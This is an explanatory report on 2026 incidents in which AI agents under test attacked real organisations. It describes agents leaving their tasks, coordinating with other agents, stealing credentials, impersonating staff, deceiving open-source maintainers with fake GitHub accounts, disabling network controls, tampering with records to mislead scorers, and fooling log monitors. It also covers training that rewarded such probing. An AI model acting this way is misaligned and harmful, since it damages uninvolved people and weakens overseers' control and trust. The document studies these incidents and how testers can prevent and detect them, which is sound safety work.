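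The analysis also gives a main reason why each agent left its task. The reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers.

OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. It also reports that agents tried to mislead the scorer, but does not present learning about the scorer as the main purpose of the attack.

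The evidence suggests that the agents wanted to understand the scorer more than it supports OpenAI's account that they wanted to steal solutions. Many agents already had the flags and were confident that their task had no intended solution to steal. Still, the two purposes are hard to separate because the record of a successful run can show both how to solve a task and what the scorer accepts, and Wijk and colleagues admit that many cases were ambiguous. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive in OpenAI's account, but an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would still have a reason to look around.

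Many agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines wrote that it might find other agents' logs, and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. Another agent, which assigned work to many others, hoped that Hugging Face was hosting the target programs. The agents it sent to check found no sign of this.

### The influence of other agents

Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. In a separate sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The agents may have treated such requests as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

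An agent's interest in its own score does not fully explain why it left its task. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to spoil their own runs so that others could learn more about the scorer. They often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective" in their reasoning. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressured some that hesitated. However, many volunteers believed they had already failed by seeing the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

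### What the agents wrote about the attack

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Wijk and colleagues searched 10 to 30 transcripts for such statements and found no case in which an agent had decided that the attack was part of the test.

These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access, and gave up the idea after another agent objected. A more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

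No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some of them wrote that reporting was not their job, or that they had no way to report, but they did not look for a way. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. GPT-5 and o3 behaved differently in ImpossibleBench when they could ask for human help, so other agents might too if they had an obvious way to report an impossible task.

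Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. Both investigations found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI.

### How reliable the transcripts are as evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of the transcripts for them. The investigators could not rule out that the model misled them, though they noticed no specific lie.

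The investigators noticed that the analysing agent tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless diagnostic test, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. Such a bias could make the attackers' reasons look better than they were. The investigators also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the figures in the table are approximate.

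OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also acknowledge that, when writing the report, they considered how to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators.

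The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI says that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not give the model solvable tasks or different instructions to see whether it still left the test. The transcripts are no substitute for that experiment, because they come from agents that used the message board. They show little about the many thousands of agents that never joined it, including any that gave up on impossible tasks.

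Even a complete set of transcripts would show only what the agents wrote. An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and a habit from training may not appear in its reasoning. OpenAI had excluded from the investigation the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on that point comes from OpenAI.

### What training had rewarded

The main model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs from training and testing, including the models' reasoning. It found that models had learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

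Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach agents to leave their tasks, because it makes rewarded behaviour more likely even when the agent broke the rules to earn the reward.

OpenAI gives two examples. In the first, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library and could only send it inputs and compare the results. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In the second, the task required a post on a test social media site to show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had more access than it should have had, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. The second task resembles the situation in July on a smaller scale, because the agent could not carry out its instruction in the permitted way but could use a weakness in the environment instead.

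This kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the main model. Cheating in general also increased, though it mostly involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. OpenAI points out that it is often hard to distinguish cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training, because users may want an agent to find an efficient shortcut.

OpenAI gives its models a tool for working together, and it believes that they extended the habit of collaborating to situations where they did not have the tool. For example, an agent might leave a note for itself in a shared service, and another agent that found the note might infer that it could use the service to collaborate. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share,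 rose sharply.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. The combination seems less surprising given OpenAI's own evidence that each part had already appeared in training. The evidence does not show how much the rewards contributed. Probing could also have increased because the model was becoming more capable, and OpenAI does not compare the run with one in which probing earned no reward.

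### Time and instructions

OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning to work with, in some cases far more than its public products allow. Agents given more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. This may be because they had more time to find it, rather than because long reasoning made them more willing to break rules. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, about 21% of agents will find it within 24 hours, even if their behaviour never changes.

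Other models have stopped when a task seemed impossible. In the original ExploitGym study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs early because they judged the flaw unusable. Stopping early can lower a model's score. Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Testers measuring a model's maximum ability therefore have a reason to prefer an agent that keeps trying, and OpenAI's main model rarely gave up.

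Instructions also seem to matter a lot. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model had the harness and standing instructions of a public OpenAI product. The instructions for Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The agents in July had only been told which flaw to use, and their standing instructions were much simpler. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much the instructions alone would have helped.

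## Tests by an outside firm that were left connected to the internet

Tests supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers before release, were connected to the internet by mistake. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta therefore reached the internet more easily than OpenAI's agents did in July, when they had to exploit unknown flaws to get out of their sandboxes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. While looking for flags, the agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest known case went unnoticed for about seven months.

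### An open connection and an invented company

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains why the company moved from single tasks to longer scenarios. A real attack usually requires many different steps, so a test of one skill is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out the whole attack. The fault arose in these longer tests.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's public account from August 2026, describes one scenario in detail. The scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a database. The agent has to explore the company's systems, find and use keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular simulates the whole company, and the agent's instructions give the company's name and the internal addresses where the agent should find it.

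Irregular's engineers had invented the name, but it matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one, which it says was not widely known. In a sealed sandbox, the match would have been harmless because agents could have found only the simulated company. With the internet connection open, they could also reach the real website. The agents stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain, and one agent strayed to another site with a similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

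Neither company fully explains why the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In its prompt, Anthropic said there was no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it. Irregular says some realistic tests need controlled internet access, so the two companies may have made different assumptions about the environment. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking all routes to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

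Anthropic's prompts also gave the agent the target's address without limiting where it could look for the flag. The false statement about internet access then gave the agent a reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope.

### One fault or several

Irregular says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's on 30 July concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". This is consistent with the name match, which Irregular says affected several of its customers, but not with Anthropic's account that the three incidents disclosed in July each involved a different scenario and only one involved a matching name. The open internet connection was a broader fault than the name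 match.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular never said how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also objected that Irregular gives three explanations for the name match: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. He thinks Irregular's plan to keep checking the names would directly address only the last. Repeated checks might also catch a match the original check missed, but Irregular does not say which explanation applies here.

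Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This argument is reasonable for the models' abilities but less convincing for their behaviour, since Anthropic's models reacted quite differently to signs that their targets were real.

### Why the fault reached several developers

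An outside evaluator can build a scenario once and use it to test many models. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and includes an older or otherwise comparable model as a baseline. Its website lists assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the open model GLM-5.2, all published within three weeks in June and July. Reusing the same tests saves time and makes the results easier to compare, but it also exposes every customer to the same faults. ComplexDiscovery says Irregular operated the environments behind all three developers' disclosures.

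The fault also lasted for months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a way onto the internet in January, and another Anthropic model found the same route in a later test. Irregular puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. They usually happened after hundreds of steps, so a developer that watched only the start of a few runs would have seen nothing wrong.

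Anthropic told Irregular, the supplier it shared with OpenAI, about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own case two days later.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It found three incidents in six runs and disclosed them on 30 July. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, from one further run. In each run, an agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, but the models still had their safety training.

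In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, mainly because the agents had written that the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, it concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements. By then it had replayed parts of the runs by cutting the log at a chosen point, changing what the agent had seen, and letting the model continue from there.

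**Claude Opus 4.7** had to find the name of a user in the invented company's chat application. In four runs, it had trouble with the simulated target and then found a real company with a nearly identical name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded all the site users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user account, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded. It also found accounts that looked like leftovers from other attempts at the same test. Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created those accounts.

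When Anthropic interrupted the log at various points to question the agent, its answers identified the company as real 89% of the time, but they also described the agent as authorised 75% of the time. Its reasoning had been that a site with the right name, reachable from the test network, must belong to the exercise. In replays, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition in the agent's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

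**Claude Mythos 5** found credentials inside the test that gave it access to the real internet. It then decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, because a document in the simulation suggested that the fictional company would install it. It spent most of the run trying to publish the package, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems exposed its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. Anthropic's July count of three organisations includes this company but not the owners of the other machines that ran the package.

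The agent had many signs that the internet was real. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Only 1% of its actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise such evidence but rarely did so during the task.

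Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the agent committed to the package. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

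Reminders quickly lost their effect. An instruction to touch only the systems named in the task made the model stop in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next step, but in 40% when the agent had taken three more steps in between. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but regards this evidence as inconclusive.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and reached the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into systems belonging to unrelated parties. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the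 company out of scope and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic cited the agent's stopping as an encouraging sign that its newest model would stop when it recognised a real target. The replays make that less certain, because the model backed off within ten actions of the original stopping point in only 5.5% of them. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

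The model gave up much more readily when it had an approved way to do so. Anthropic added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty by giving a reason. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, the model with this instruction always quit within four steps.

In the original run, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using, and it recognised that the task was now impossible. But the command for ending the task didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. After eight attempts to quit, the agent broke into an outside party's machine using a password it had found there. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. It stopped when it had used up its text budget.

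This agent had fewer doubts about its surroundings than Mythos 5, and it never described them as simulated. It mostly assumed that the machines were part of the exercise, and mentioned that they might belong to someone outside it in 1% of its reasoning passages. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it always claimed to be authorised. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* attributes the test, like the other three, to Irregular. Anthropic considers this case less worrying because the agent tried to stop, but has not yet studied it as closely as the others.

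### OpenAI's and Meta's cases

OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August. The invented name again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the website through a basic weakness. According to Irregular's investigation, the model then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. By the time of the disclosure, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI does not name the model or date the test. It says the model mistook the website for part of the simulation, but it provides no excerpts from the model's reasoning and reports no replays. Anthropic initially gave much the same explanation for its own incidents, so OpenAI's should count as provisional.

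Meta has published less. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes a CNN article reporting that a Meta spokesperson confirmed an incident on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability" in an outside service. The Star also reports that Meta was still investigating.

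The name of the model and the more serious details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company's systems and changed them. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), citing press reports, says the test was a capture-the-flag task and questions Meta's containment and its ability to detect unusual behaviour during a test. Irregular published its assessment of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, so the incident may have happened before then.

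| Developer and model | Date of test | Date of disclosure | Who noticed | Signs that the target was real, and the agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic, in August | Briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated to the test, but broke in |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Anthropic, on 24 July at the latest | Recognised a real company and continued |
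| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Anthropic, on 24 July at the latest | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Apparently June 2026, from a date in its reasoning | 30 July | Anthropic, on 24 July at the latest | Misread the signs at first, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | 4 August | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Mistook the website for part of the test, according to OpenAI |
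| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | 5 August | Not stated | Not stated |

### What a review of past runs can find

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have learned of them without a search of old logs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

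This first review covered 141,006 runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so Anthropic used AI agents to search the logs.

The first review missed the January incident because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting logs for METR, Anthropic discovered that another set of runs also had access. Selecting runs this way is a weak defence against a misconfigured test, because the original problem was that people were wrong about which runs had internet access.

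Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It scanned them automatically for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts (about 2%) more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse, though milder cases may exist. Another serious case is therefore less likely, but Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and a new kind of incident might be harder to recognise.

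Logs from cyber tests are especially hard to search for attacks on real systems because they are full of attacks that the tester asked for. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of these legitimate actions too. A reviewer has to know which systems belonged to the test, since attacks on simulated and real companies can look the same in the logs.

The agent's reasoning can help or mislead the reviewer. Anthropic applied its regular monitor for past runs to the incidents. On the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's repeated claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. On the research model's run, the monitor caught the incident only because the agent eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company, and it flagged nothing when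 given the actions alone. Reviewers therefore have reason to check each log both with and without the reasoning.

Even a thorough review may come too late to prevent harm. The research model left its test by the same route the early Opus 4.6 had used in January. If someone had read the January log at the time, Irregular could have closed that route before the later break-in.

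## Tests run with internet access on purpose

Irregular's tests were open to the internet by mistake, but other testers have connected agents to it deliberately. AISI did so for 122 runs in late July 2026, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, gave agents an impossible task that led them to attack Epoch AI's live website. Trajectory had not asked Epoch first.

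### AISI's runs in July

AISI tested seven models while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems it had to leave alone, but it did not specify how the agent could use the internet.

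AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had internet access to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI also switched off the developers' classifiers. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, but the public had no similar protection. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers.

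AISI had reason to be careful. Four days before the runs began, it had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had used its internet access to attack AISI's infrastructure. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with older models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

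### Pressure on a software maintainer

In the most serious case, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 could not get into the simulated network directly and tried a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that the target might install). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent picked out two real developers, neither connected to the test, because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain names.

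The agent created several fake accounts on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It proposed a change to the project that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malware. It used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change, and it emailed the developers to press them to accept it. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it, put in a different version of the malware and claimed to have corrected an honest mistake.

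The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm from this or any other action in the 122 runs, but it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier. Its finding also seems to leave out the time and trouble it took people to deal with the agent.

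The unauthorised activity started on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had contacted. By the time of its technical report, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews.

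### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in the same run, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

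Runs are a better basis for comparison than actions because most of the 17 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's long attempt at the supply-chain attack, and a single action can cover a lot of activity. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions included using another agent's GitHub credentials, trying to recover an account and registering with several outside network services. In the other, the model made a server reachable from the public internet. The server carried attack code, but the set-up did not work.

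Mythos 5 left its task in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One Mythos 5 agent had published its own GitHub credentials with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The credentials GPT-5.6 Sol used also came from another developer's agent, so Mythos 5 may have contributed to its one bad run. The evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely to leave its task is therefore fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

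AISI's overall rate of about one run in 12 is far higher than the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first review of past tests. But Anthropic counted only runs that led to a break-in, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet. AISI's ranges were also very hard, and the two models that took these actions were among the most capable available.

### What kept the agent going

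An error in the prompt made some runs harder than AISI had intended and led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the range only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI thinks tasks that seem impossible push models towards breaking rules, much as they did in OpenAI's tests earlier that month. But this cannot explain every case, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still left its task.

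It is also hard to establish what the agent believed about its surroundings. At one point it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," but it still seems to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued the attack even when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When AISI asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often agreed that it would and carried on. When Anthropic replayed the run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

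The 83% applies only from that point in the log, after the agent's earlier attempts had failed, so it is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack from the beginning of a test. The comparison with the other models is more informative, because all four faced a similar situation and the other three usually did not attack. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away" from the attack once it had begun. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers was not enough to change its course. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

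### The same attack in a simulation

In September, AISI published a test that reproduced the July situation without involving real people. It simulated the internet as well as the target network, including open-source projects and the developers who review changes to them. It then ran three OpenAI models with their cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside its task:

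- GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%
- GPT-5.5: none

GPT-6 Astra's methods resembled those of Mythos 5 in July. It invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which the agent first won trust with harmless contributions, and the simulated reviewer then accepted the malicious code.

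These percentages depend on the design of the simulation. Punto Informatico reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which had already exhausted the easier routes. The attack success rate also depends on how easily the simulated reviewer is deceived, and the real maintainer in July refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% is therefore not directly comparable to its rate of one run in 35 on the open internet, which counts any unsanctioned action and includes no completed supply-chain attack.

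AISI then changed the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often requested permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Because the reply was ambiguous, some of these attacks may reflect a generous reading of the instructions.

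AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects its targets are not real may attack them more freely than it would real ones, or it may behave better because it thinks it is being tested. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct if the models behave differently under the two sets of test conditions. AISI's agents had a very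 hard task and an obvious way to attack someone outside it. A model can stay within a clearly marked boundary in one test and still look for a way round a difficult problem in another, so neither result shows how well a model keeps to its task in general.

### The attack on Epoch AI's website

To study what agents do when they cannot complete a task, Trajectory Labs asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. This was not a hacking test, and the protections built into the model's public interface stayed on. Trajectory identifies the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

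On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and the private logs of FrontierMath tests. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports 80 agents in the experiment, a figure that may cover more than the first day. Trajectory had not told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone.

Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that within three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy service Epoch had put on the site. In some messages they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's data. In a later investigation, Epoch also found an attempt to attack its database and more than 200 attempts to open the FrontierMath logs.

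Epoch had set up the decoy to attract the agents, and it received more than three requests a second. That rate shows how persistent the agents were but does not measure damage, and TecnoAndroid describes no successful theft from the live site. Trajectory discovered what had happened when it read the transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. By then Epoch had been dealing with the agents for hours.

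The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents realised that they were using a copy and found the real site again. Trajectory blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. Trajectory then blocked all direct connections, and an agent retrieved the site's public pages through another company's service.

The agents also used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. One agent posted a way to bypass the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used that method to obtain credentials and complete its task.

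From 26 October, Epoch agreed to more tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents made more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy, attacked the database again and impersonated more people. Trajectory also tested agents in sealed environments with no network. There it gave them a fake control that appeared to block the connection, and the agents disabled it in all three runs that finished.

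| Test | What Epoch had agreed to | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Live website, 20 October | Nothing | Probed the site, impersonated staff and looked for private logs |
| Local copy, 23 October | Tests on the copy | Found their way back to the real site |
| Internet access, from 26 October | Tests that could reach its real systems | Continued the attacks and impersonation |
| Sealed environment | No access to its real systems | Disabled a fake network control |

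GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory halted all its safety tests on 2 November. Trajectory has admitted that it should have had Epoch's permission from the start and that its safeguards were inadequate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

The experiment is weak evidence about how often agents attack websites in ordinary use, because Trajectory made the task impossible and told the agents never to give up. In ImpossibleBench and in Anthropic's replays, agents behaved much better when they had an acceptable way to stop, which Trajectory's instructions ruled out. The results do show that agents can start attacking real systems in a test unrelated to hacking, even with the model's usual protections on.

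### Whose consent a tester needs

Epoch could give informed consent on 26 October because it knew what the agents were likely to do and which of its systems they would attack. It had watched them for three hours and helped plan the new tests. Its earlier agreement to tests on a local copy meant much less, because the agents reached the live site anyway.

Epoch gave its full consent, but only on its own behalf. On 23 October, the agents had already used another company's service to retrieve pages. A tester who asks one organisation for permission and then provides open internet access still exposes everyone else the agents might contact.

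Getting consent is impractical for a test like AISI's. The Mythos 5 agent chose two developers because of chance matches, so AISI could not have known beforehand whom to ask. It could have asked GitHub, but GitHub cannot agree to malware and false identities on behalf of its users. AISI informed the people affected afterwards, which helped them check their systems but gave them no choice about taking part.

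Some of the realism of these tests comes from not asking permission, since human attackers don't ask either. A maintainer who expects a malicious proposal will examine it more carefully than usual, so prior consent would change the result. Security teams often face this problem when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and they can usually solve it by getting the employer's approval. But nobody can approve a test on behalf of everyone an agent can reach on the internet.

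### What the real internet adds

Internet access can raise an agent's measured ability by letting it look things up and download tools. Without it, the agent may fail for lack of a tool that any real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as the practical reason for leaving its ranges open to the internet. A tester can instead provide an internal collection of tools, but in OpenAI's case the agents got out through the package service that did this.

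For the most capable models, the lack of an internet connection seems to matter less than it used to. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, which imitates the well-defended network of a research company. AISI ran all the tests with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The models built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI published no comparison with internet access, so the models might have done better with it, but the closed test was enough to show a very high level of ability.

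Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy, a closed range, had no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and no security staff responding to alerts. Most real organisations have all three, as well as old and untidy systems, so success in Zero Energy doesn't prove that the models could take over a typical company. Testers could add many of these features to a simulation. Open internet access does not supply them, because the target in AISI's July tests was also a simulated network.

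The stronger case for real conditions concerns conduct, because a simulation built around known failures may miss a new one that open internet access would reveal. Before July, AISI had never seen an agent direct this kind of sustained deception at real people without specific instructions. It could run its September simulation because it had learned from the July incident what to look for. AISI acknowledges that fully assessing a model also requires finding failures that earlier models have not shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

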